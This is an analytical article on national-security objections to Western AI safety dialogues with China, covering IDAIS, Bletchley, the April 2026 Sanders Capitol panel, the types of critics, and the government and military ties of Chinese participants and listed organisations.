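# National-Security Criticism of Western AI Safety Engagement with China

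## What the engagement consists of and who objects to it

Since 2023, scientists, think tanks and governments in Western countries have been talking with Chinese counterparts about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. "Safety engagement" refers to these talks and the joint statements and research they produce. Supporters think some of the dangers would affect every country, so even rivals have a reason to manage them together. The critics, most of them American, think Beijing gains prestige, information or time from the engagement, and that the wider campaign for AI safety rules slows down only the countries where the campaigners have influence.

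The argument is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and about what may come after it. Several of the companies that build these models aim to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Training and running models takes compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. American firms design the best of those chips, which gives the US government leverage. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and the Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. These rules keep changing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the best chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's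 second-tier H200, and that the Commerce Department had just tightened access to overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

### The tracks of dialogue

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part, and Track 1 talks are between governments. The example on AI is the May 2024 meeting of American and Chinese officials in Geneva, which left many on the American side dissatisfied. It was still the only official round two years later, according to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

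Track 2 dialogues involve only private experts, who can float an idea without committing a state to it. One example that both critics and defenders know is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Beijing's Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs, but people from AI companies do sign the dialogues' statements. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed the one from Beijing, and a researcher at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, signed the one from Venice.

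Track 1.5 dialogue mixes officials with private experts, as did a November 2024 meeting in San Francisco where the US Commerce Department convened the new international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. China was not among the ten founding members, but individual experts from Chinese institutions joined some of the sessions, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

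In practice the categories overlap. IDAIS is a track 2 series, but after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in person, and policymakers joined the second day in Venice. Critics who object to private scientists lobbying the Chinese state, or to the state having such easy access to the scientists, are objecting more to this contact with officials than to the seminars that precede it.

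The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "AI safety". The Mandarin word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and DigiChina points out that Chinese policy institutes were writing about AI *anquan* in 2018, before today's AI safety community had taken shape. The Geopolitechs author, who has sat in on track 2 exchanges, describes Chinese participants as mostly concerned with current issues such as chip restrictions, the filing of models with regulators, content rules and copyright in training data. The Americans want to talk about catastrophe and loss of control, such as models that learn to deceive people or act on their own once connected to tools. Some American participants propose cooperating on testing, risk frameworks and standards without sharing core models or sensitive technical details. Suggested starting points include red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find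 its weaknesses) and biosecurity assessment. Critics and defenders disagree about whether it is possible to share the testing and hold back the rest.

### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

The series of meetings began on 31 October 2023 with the first IDAIS meeting at Ditchley Park near Oxford, where scientists from China, the US, Britain and elsewhere jointly called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI. The British government had invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which opened the next day. Some people fiercely opposed China's presence. China sent a group of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, and signed the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety.

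The network was less inclusive than promised. Chinese representatives attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Zhipu AI signed the voluntary safety commitments for companies there. But China was not among the governments that agreed to build the network of institutes, and it had no formal membership when the network met in San Francisco that November. DigiChina could not establish why. China had no institute of its own to send then, and the organisers may also have preferred like-minded partners. In February 2025, just before the next summit in Paris, eight Chinese institutions appeared under the name China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which organisers of the Paris events listed as China's equivalent of a safety institute.

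IDAIS meetings continued during this period. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists recommended red lines for AI development, including a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. IDAIS reports that the Chinese officials who heard the proposal were enthusiastic, but this is the organisers' own account and deserves some caution. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists issued a statement that treated AI safety as a "global public good" and proposed that states set it apart as an area of cooperation. In Shanghai in July 2025, they turned to deception by AI systems and asked for mandatory safety evaluations and red lines that an international body could verify. As of July 2026, the IDAIS website listed no meeting for 2026.

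Official talks, meanwhile, had nearly stopped. According to Geopolitechs, the second Trump administration was rather cold towards safety talks in its first year, and chips took up most of the negotiations. Geopolitechs attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected partners. On 24 April 2026 a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at the Beijing summit in May to launch a new round of AI safety talks.

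Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a slightly more definite result. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to report. According to the White House, the two sides also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI". But the bulletin from Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses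 "artificial intelligence" throughout.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the new dialogue would let the two countries share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the meeting, the November round of talks was still due and officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). At the summit, Xi urged coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules for AI. Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on one thing, that a human must always take part in major military decisions made with AI. The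 presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

For about two years, the engagement that critics attacked was conducted largely by professors and non-profits. Then a Republican president who says that whoever leads in AI "wins" reopened the official channel. This makes it harder than it was in 2024 to object to all talks with Beijing, at least for the president's supporters. It does little to weaken objections to particular kinds of talks or to domestic safety rules.

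### The critics

The critics fall into three groups with different aims, and they agree with one another less than a list of their objections would suggest.

China hawks see the Chinese government as an adversary to contain and outcompete. One of their bases in Congress is the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which began work in 2023. Many hawks regard AI as extremely dangerous and want to keep it out of Beijing's hands for that reason. Some therefore favour strict chip controls and strict security inside American laboratories to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Hawks disagree with safety advocates about China and about which precautions should come first, but the two camps can be quite close on what the government should demand of AI companies.

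Accelerationist investors want AI built as fast as possible and oppose rules that would slow it. They cite China mostly as a reason against regulation, arguing that China wins if American companies have to stop for safety tests and Chinese companies do not. Some of these investors also oppose chip controls, arguing that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware while a ban pushes them to build their own. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, has attacked safety regulation and defended the sale of Nvidia chips to China. Hawks think such sales give away the most valuable thing the United States has. Investors also have a financial stake in the outcome, which does not refute their arguments but is a reason to check which of them someone with no financial stake would also make.

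Officials are the hardest to place because they hold several positions at once. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported before the September summit that Trump had repeatedly warned that regulating AI could let China overtake America. He then agreed to the dialogue but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Bessent, who prepared the incident channel with Chinese officials, maintains that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He has had to play down differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Most of these officials reject rules that bind American companies but object much less to talking to Beijing.

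Views on chips, safety rules and talks vary independently, including among advocates of AI safety. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown of AI development. He wanted the US to keep its chip restrictions and slow China's progress too, but he wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. A China hawk would approve of his position on chips, while an accelerationist would see him as the problem. The Chinese foreign ministry responded to the essay by condemning "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called his proposals a "Cold War playbook".

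### What a claim of harm has to show

The various accusations against engagement all claim that Beijing gains something of value, that it would not have gained this otherwise, or not as soon, and that the West loses more than it gains. The thing of value may be prestige, technical knowledge, intelligence about Western plans, or time, as when a safety rule delays an American company and a Chinese rival narrows the gap. A critic must establish all three points for a claim against engagement or safety advocacy to hold.

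The first is transfer. The critic should be able to name what passed and how, such as the specific document, meeting or delayed model. The possibility of a leak at a conference is a reason for care, but it is a much weaker objection than an actual leak.

The second is what would have happened without the engagement. IDAIS publishes its statements in English and Chinese, so their text cannot count as a leak, though what a scientist tells a Chinese official in private might. Estimates that Geopolitechs collected in May 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly six to twelve months behind the best American ones. With a gap that short, Chinese laboratories would soon work out for themselves much of what they might learn in a seminar. This defense is limited, because hawks think even a lead of some months is worth protecting.

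The third test is balance, where the evidence is thinnest. The gains are real but hard to measure. Former US officials argued in July 2026, in Chow's report, that safety talks give Washington a view of Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The main hoped-for gain is a lower chance of disaster, and its size depends on how likely one thinks a disaster is. Someone who puts the danger near zero will see almost no benefit and count even a trivial leak as a net loss, while someone who thinks the danger is large will accept quite serious leaks. Evidence about China will not settle that disagreement. The benefit of engagement should also be weighed against all the alleged harms combined, because weighing it against each one separately can make engagement look worthwhile even when the harms together outweigh it.

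Chinese analysts make a similar calculation about their own government's participation. Geopolitechs reports that some suspect the US of seeking guardrails to constrain others when its lead is small, and turning to pressure when its lead is large. Some also worry that joint evaluations of models would become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies. The two sides cannot both lose more intelligence than they gain from the same meeting, but each can reveal something it would rather have kept secret.

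## Whether joint events give Beijing legitimacy

When a Chinese expert with a state post speaks beside Western scientists or ministers, the audience may come to see the expert's institution as an ordinary regulator, much like its counterparts in London or Washington. Critics think Beijing can then cite the event to persuade the Chinese public that foreigners respect its approach to AI. It can also cite the event to persuade the United Nations, or countries that have yet to choose whose rules to follow, that even Americans treat China as a responsible partner. The harm comes when this leads a government to give Chinese rules more weight than it otherwise would have.

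Defenders of engagement agree with critics that China wants international standing. An essay on the MIT website of Rafael Reif, the university's former president, argues that Beijing "wants to be seen as a responsible global power" and gives this as a reason to expect that China would agree to talk. The two sides disagree about whether joint events give China that standing without the West getting anything in return.

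### The Capitol panel of April 2026

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, chaired a discussion at the Capitol on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. It was livestreamed and lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Two of the speakers were Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The other two, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined by video from China, though some headlines suggested they had travelled to Washington. Xue heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety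 and Governance and sits on the same committee. The audience in the room consisted largely of congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

The newsletter Pekingnology published a full transcript, *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, so the accusations can be compared with what the two men said. Zeng spoke mostly about the technology. He argued that nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, can be kept safe, and he recalled that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement calling for a stop to it. His institute had sorted AI safety threats into 94 classes and found a human precedent for every one, so he called AI "a mirror" of the people whose data trained it. He disagreed with Krueger's gloomier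 forecast and thought a future AI might be "super altruistic". He also said there was no reason to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. This was not just a Chinese position, since Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed on human control of nuclear decisions in November 2024, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts.

Xue talked more about policy. He called international efforts "fragmented" and blamed uncertainty about the risks, slow governments and the rivalry between the major AI powers. When Sanders asked what China was doing to regulate AI, Xue described a system that acts quickly, accepts gaps and fixes them later, and avoids heavy punishment except where there is a clear danger to the public. He admitted it "still has weaknesses and problems". He called the idea of a US-China AI race an "inaccurate narrative" and proposed that the two countries work together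 on safety standards, technology and protocols, and help poorer countries gain access to AI.

Critics of the panel could have made more of this exchange. When Sanders asked about protecting children, Xue mentioned new Chinese rules to ensure that online information is "accurate" and "true". In a country where the state censors the news, such rules do more than protect children. Neither Sanders nor the other panellists asked about that, or about surveillance, and a reader commenting on Pekingnology's transcript complained that they had ignored authoritarian rulers' use of AI. Zeng said that scientists need to keep "a very independent role" and counted himself and Xue among the scientists, although both advise the Chinese government. This is close to what critics who make the legitimacy argument would expect, since a state adviser described the state's system in mild terms to an American audience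 and the host did not press him. Sanders did at least read out both men's committee posts when he introduced them, so the audience knew who was speaking.

### What the objectors objected to

Much of the criticism came before the event, so it concerned the invitation more than what the speakers said. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". According to Domino Theory, his post also compared the panel to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, the late socialist president of Venezuela. Bessent added that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning", according to Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the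 Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News (2026) that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought them overstated, and that Americans should discuss such things without foreign adversaries as partners.

The legitimacy claim appears most plainly in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026), a column by Joe Grogan, who advised Donald Trump on domestic policy in 2019 and 2020. Grogan wrote that the two men's presence "served to legitimize China's AI playbook" and undercut the administration's effort to keep American AI dominant. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, raised the related issue of reciprocity. Beijing had just blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had already moved to Singapore, and he objected to offering "a seat at the table" to a government that shuts American companies out.

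Other objections have little to do with legitimacy, though they often appear alongside that argument. Senator Dave McCormick called the panel "crazy" in a Fox interview with Maria Bartiromo, citing China's record of espionage and intellectual property theft. But a public livestream is unlikely to reveal secrets. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders "a threat to national security" on the day of the panel. His reasons, as quoted in Crooks and Liars' *House Intelligence Chair Calls Bernie Sanders A 'Threat To National Security'* (2026), were that Sanders had visited the Soviet Union and "embraces Chinese communism". That accusation concerns Sanders's loyalties and would give no reason to object if a different senator held the same event.

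A *Washington Post* editorial's headline called Sanders's idea of cooperation on AI a dangerous fantasy. Pekingnology quotes the editorial as saying that Xue and Zeng argued for bringing in the United Nations to create guardrails. This overstates what they said on the panel. Xue listed UN bodies among the efforts he found fragmented, and Zeng mentioned that he had once briefed the Security Council, but neither proposed that the UN write rules for AI. Bessent's charge doesn't match the transcript either, because the calls for American regulation came from Tegmark, who wants AI companies to meet safety standards before they sell a product, and from Krueger.

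Jack Butler attacked the premise of cooperation in a *Wall Street Journal* column, which the blog Power Line reprinted in *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026). Sanders had compared AI to nuclear weapons, on which Washington and Moscow made deals during the Cold War. Butler replied that the Soviets often broke those deals and complied only because of credible American force. The thought of a totalitarian rival shaping the future of AI scared him more than anything else about the technology.

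### The replies

Tegmark had answered part of this on the panel. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other, he said, but each knew that a nuclear war would destroy his own country. If whoever builds superintelligence first also loses control of it, neither government wants to build it, and an agreement can rest on self-interest. But a leader in Beijing or Washington who expects to keep control of superintelligence has a motive to cheat, and then Butler is right that somebody must enforce the deal. Tegmark also thinks much of the talk about China serves a purpose at home. He said on a podcast quoted by NonZero, a newsletter critical of hostility towards China, that American companies avoid regulation by saying "But China!" This may well explain why some people raise the objection so loudly, but it doesn't settle whether Beijing gains standing from joint events.

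Sanders had a simpler reply to Bessent and Andreessen. In Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), he argued that if Trump could sit down with Xi, as Trump planned to do in May, "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China". This was awkward for Bessent, whose own department had already announced that AI would be on the agenda for Trump's trip. Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May, fifteen days after the panel. Lawder reported for Reuters that Bessent told CNBC that week that it was "of utmost importance" for the US to keep its lead in AI, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, issued by the senator's office and dated 11 May, welcomed the talks and urged the two presidents to let scientists share technical information and to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

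This makes Bessent only partly inconsistent. Unlike a senator in the minority, he negotiates for the United States and can ask for something in return, and he had complained about foreigners advising on American rules, not about meeting them. *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that in late June he was still saying that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI. Some advocates of AI safety draw a similar line. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Axios for *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* that the government should talk to China about AI only "from a position of strength".

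This comparison hurts the legitimacy argument more than it hurts Bessent. If sharing a platform raises Beijing's standing, a televised summit between two presidents must raise it far more than a video call with two professors. Xinhua even issued an urgent bulletin about the September agreement on an official AI dialogue. Someone who accepts the summits can still object to the panel, but needs another reason, such as getting nothing in return.

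### The invitation to Bletchley

The British government faced the same objection in 2023 over inviting China to the Bletchley Park summit. Former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing regards AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security, and so could not share the other guests' aims. In a speech a few days before the summit, Sunak answered that any serious AI strategy had to include at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

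Sunak's government limited China's participation in the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The Chinese delegation took part on the first day and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was not legally binding. Its signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and committed to work together on identifying the risks. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading AI companies on testing new models before and after their release.

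Bletchley gave China much more legitimacy than the Capitol panel did. A government hosted it, the Chinese delegation included a vice minister, and China signed an official text alongside the US and Britain. But Britain also gained, because other governments can quote the text's description of the danger back to Beijing. Sanders had no power to obtain a Chinese signature.

As DigiChina points out, the Chinese foreign ministry published a "Global AI Governance Initiative" only days before the Bletchley summit, and the State Council had declared as early as 2017 that China would take an active part in governing AI worldwide. China would have sought a leading role even without an invitation to the summit. The summit may have added an audience that included ministers from countries allied with the US.

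### What Beijing did with the events

Tsinghua University is the clearest example of a Chinese institution using the Sanders panel. On 13 May, the day before Trump met Xi, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), an article from the university's Institute for AI International Governance, reported a "joint warning at a public meeting on Capitol Hill" by scholars from both countries. Most of the article is Sanders's questions to Xue and Xue's answers. It omits the remarks by Zeng, Tegmark and Krueger and the exchange about children and online information.

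Tsinghua's version contains a question that does not appear in Pekingnology's transcript. In it, Sanders recalls that Xue once called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room" and invites him to talk about how countries can cooperate. In the transcript, Sanders asks the panel a general question about the lessons of history, Zeng answers, and Xue then asks to add something. The Tsinghua text probably follows notes prepared beforehand, but it still looks more like an interview between an American senator and a Chinese scholar than the event did.

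The article is evidence that a Chinese institution draws prestige from such events, and a critic could fairly cite it, but it is rather mild. It never suggests that Sanders approved of Chinese regulation, and it keeps Xue's admission that the system has weaknesses. It presents Xue as the dean of a university institute and leaves out his chairmanship of the national expert committee. An article meant to show Congress treating a Chinese state body as a normal regulator would probably have mentioned the committee. Any university might publish a similar article after one of its professors spoke to a US senator.

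Both speakers also had international standing long before April 2026. Sanders introduced Xue as a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Zeng as a member of the UN's advisory board on AI. Fox News noted that Zeng had helped develop the AI ethics recommendation of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. The evening with Sanders probably added very little to their standing among UN diplomats, though it may have made them better known to the American left.

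The last step of the argument requires that one of these events moved a government closer to China's position. Grogan, Butler and Harrigan named no such government and no rule that had changed. Rosen (2026) discussed the panel more than two months later in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He called Sanders's efforts "ill-conceived" and said that China was benefiting from them, but his evidence concerned covert social media accounts unconnected to Xue or Zeng.

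At first, the record after Bletchley counts against the claim that joint events give Beijing legitimacy. China's signature did not get it into the network of AI safety institutes, whose founding members included Kenya and Singapore. When CnAISDA later appeared as China's counterpart to those institutes, DigiChina found that its website existed only in English and described the group as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with institutes abroad. This suggests that CnAISDA was designed largely for a foreign audience, which supports the critics' view of Beijing's motive. It also suggests that exclusion did not remove that motive, and that China, to gain admission, adopted a format Britain and the US had invented. Zeng's institute was not among CnAISDA's members.

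Governments and companies abroad have stronger reasons than a conference to trust China or distrust the United States. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of Trump's "helter-skelter" regulation of AI, who thought it helped China present itself as "the responsible actor" that supplies cheap open-weight models, which anyone may download. The same article reported a warning from senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand, that sudden limits on access to American models could create "an opening for the PRC". Foreign customers who fear losing access may turn to Chinese systems instead. A hospital or ministry that does so gives China the kind of influence the critics fear, whether or not joint events affected its decision.

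The panel seems to have affected the reputation of American safety advocates more than that of the Chinese government. Nathan Leamer, who directs Build American AI, a group with funding from the AI industry, told his followers that Sanders had let "2 members of CCP-controlled organizations" join an event against innovation. A *New York Post* columnist wrote that Chinese officials were now part of a coalition to slow American AI, according to NonZero. Grogan also used the panel to attack Sanders's bill for a moratorium on new data centres, although neither Chinese speaker had mentioned them. Organisers of joint events in Washington can expect such attacks, and could prepare by publicly asking their Chinese guests about censorship and surveillance.

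## State and military ties of the Chinese participants

Some critics of the Capitol panel think that anyone Beijing allows to speak at such an event must be speaking for Beijing. Fox News reported Pat Harrigan's complaint that Xue Lan's employer, Tsinghua University, has "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party". Every leading university in China, including Tsinghua, has such ties, so they reveal little about Xue in particular.

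### Why independence is hard in China

A party committee leads every public university in China, and the president works under it. University presidents are generally party officials, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Research priorities therefore follow national goals, and the state provides much of the funding. Chinese leaders also take a good deal of technical advice from professors, who are a main channel for new policy ideas. An expert on AI governance with no official connections would be hard to find in Beijing, and would probably have little influence.

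Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep secret what they know of it. Fox News reported in December 2025 that Strategy Risks, an American consultancy, thinks this and related laws compel every Chinese organisation, including civilian laboratories, to share information with the security services. The duty alone is not evidence that an agency has asked any particular professor for help. But a professor who received such a request could hardly refuse it, and could not warn foreign colleagues. A Western participant should assume that anything said in private might reach an intelligence agency.

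Military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian institutions and the armed forces, makes it even harder to tell who works for the military. Kharon, a firm that sells research on sanctions and security risks, reported that a national laboratory in the materials school of Shanghai Jiao Tong University took part in hypersonic weapons research, including work on parts for anti-ship missiles. At the same time, the laboratory and the university had joint institutes and research ties with American universities and companies.

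American law defines military ties broadly. The Defense Department keeps a list of "Chinese Military Companies", and under the act that created the list, affiliation with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology can make a company a "military-civil fusion contributor". That ministry oversees much of China's technology industry, so the term can cover firms that have never worked on weapons. The department added 65 entities to the list and removed ten in June 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

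### Who has which ties

Critics often conflate four kinds of tie that raise quite different concerns. A job at a state university or laboratory is the weakest, since most prominent Chinese scientists outside industry have one. A seat on a government advisory body shows that officials want the person's advice. An organisation is on the Entity List because a committee of US officials found reasonable cause to believe that it threatens American security or foreign policy. Documented defence research is the strongest tie, and a critic has to point to a contract, a paper or a weapon to show it.

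The table sorts the main participants using Singer and colleagues' profiles, the IDAIS list of signatories, Concordia AI's description of itself and the 2025 Entity List notices. A dash means that no state or military tie appears in these sources.

| Participant | State post or status | Government advisory role | Entity List | First IDAIS statement signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua University | – | – | October 2023 |
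| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean at Tsinghua University | – | – | October 2023 |
| Fu Ying | Heads a Tsinghua centre; former vice minister of foreign affairs | – | – | March 2024 |
| Xue Lan | Dean at Tsinghua University | Chair, now or formerly, of a national expert committee on AI; adviser to the State Council | – | March 2024 |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Member of a national committee on AI governance | – | October 2023 |
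| Tsinghua University | State university | Through Xue | – | October 2023, through Yao and Zhang |
| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | State-backed laboratory | – | 25 March 2025 | October 2023, through its founding chairman |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | – | – | September 2024, through two researchers |
| Zhipu AI | Company | – | 16 January 2025 | March 2024, through its chief executive |
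| Concordia AI | Independent, by its own account | Sits on national standards committees; advises government bodies | – | – |

Yao and Zhang have the weakest state and military ties of the five individuals. Zhang used to be president of Baidu, the Chinese internet company. Xi Jinping praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter in 2024, but this honour did not give him an official position. Yao is one of the most outspoken Chinese scientists on the danger of AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

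It is unclear whether Xue still chairs the expert committee. Singer and colleagues described him as a former chair in June 2025, but Fox News described him as the current chair in April 2026. The committee advises the Ministry of Science and Technology, and in 2021 it issued ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control at all times. Xue is also an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

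Fu Ying is harder to classify because her strongest tie is to her former post as vice minister. Her Tsinghua centre has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Someone with that background who runs such talks is closer to being a channel between governments than a computer scientist is.

The IDAIS list of signatories gives no post for Fu. It identifies Xue by his Tsinghua titles and Zeng by his research posts and a seat on a UN advisory body, but leaves out their work for Chinese government committees. A reader relying only on the list could mistake all three for ordinary academics. This is a fair complaint against the organisers, who could easily correct the list.

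Concordia AI advises the Chinese state but is not part of it. Its founder, Brian Tse, called it an "independent social enterprise" in *Chinese AI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He also said that it sits on national standards committees, gives government bodies expert advice and co-wrote an AI risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Tse did some work for BAAI before founding Concordia, and around 2019 he advised OpenAI. He said that technology and policy people in Chinese cities are "quite intertwined", unlike those in Silicon Valley and Washington.

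### The two Entity List cases

The Biden administration added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List on 16 January 2025, and the Trump administration added BAAI on 25 March. Leaders of both organisations took part in IDAIS.

According to the 2025 Federal Register notice on Zhipu, the companies it names advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The charge against BAAI is more specific. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says that BAAI and a second Beijing company acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of military modernisation. It also says that "these entities" had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, but does not specify which of the two made the chips.

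That would amount to defence research, but neither notice names a project, a customer or a weapon. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide which organisations to list. They need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation is involved in harmful activity or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. They can add an organisation by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one. A listing deserves some weight because these officials can see intelligence that outsiders cannot, but it is much weaker evidence than public documentation would be.

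Both organisations denied the accusations. Zhipu said the decision lacked a factual basis (Reuters, *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion*, 2025). BAAI used nearly the same words and called itself a private non-profit institution (MLex, *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion*, 2025). That description is hard to accept as it stands, because Singer and colleagues class BAAI as a government-backed research centre. BAAI also said that its research is publicly accessible and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety, according to the state-run China Daily (Cheng, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, 2025). Neither point answers the charge, because an army can use published research and an institute that discusses safety abroad can still work for the military at home.

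Both organisations joined the dialogues before the United States listed them. Zhang HongJiang, BAAI's founding chairman, signed the first IDAIS statement about seventeen months before BAAI's listing, and two other BAAI leaders signed in Beijing in March 2024. Zhipu's chief executive also signed in Beijing, ten months before his company's listing, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, signed in Venice that September. The organisers therefore did not ignore a blacklist, but the officials gave no dates for the activity they cited, so the order of events doesn't clear the two organisations. IDAIS's account of its July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, the first after the listings, names several prominent Chinese attendees, none from BAAI or Zhipu, but it does not name everyone who came.

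A US Entity List designation doesn't forbid conversation or restrict published research, but it can still discourage contact. Singer and colleagues expected BAAI's listing to hinder American contact with CnAISDA's members, and The Wire China (2025) argued that it would make international cooperation on AI risks harder. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted a similar effect from Zhipu's listing and called the company's closeness to the Chinese government double-edged.

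Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory appear in neither notice, but their absence is weaker evidence against military ties than it once would have been. Between 2018 and 2024 the Commerce Department added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average. From October 2025 to 26 June 2026 it added none, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). An organisation could have done extensive military work in those months without being added.

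The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, has judged Tsinghua more harshly than the Commerce Department has. In 2019 it rated Chinese universities by their defence and security links and called Tsinghua "very high risk". The rating covers the whole university, so it is a reason to ask which laboratory a Tsinghua scientist works in, but not evidence that Yao, Zhang or Xue has worked on weapons.

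### Who is behind CnAISDA

CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, and its listed phone number and address are Tsinghua's. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and found no sign that it has its own budget, staff or research team. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA does not test AI models itself, although some of its members do. It mainly represents China abroad, and it also advises the Chinese government.

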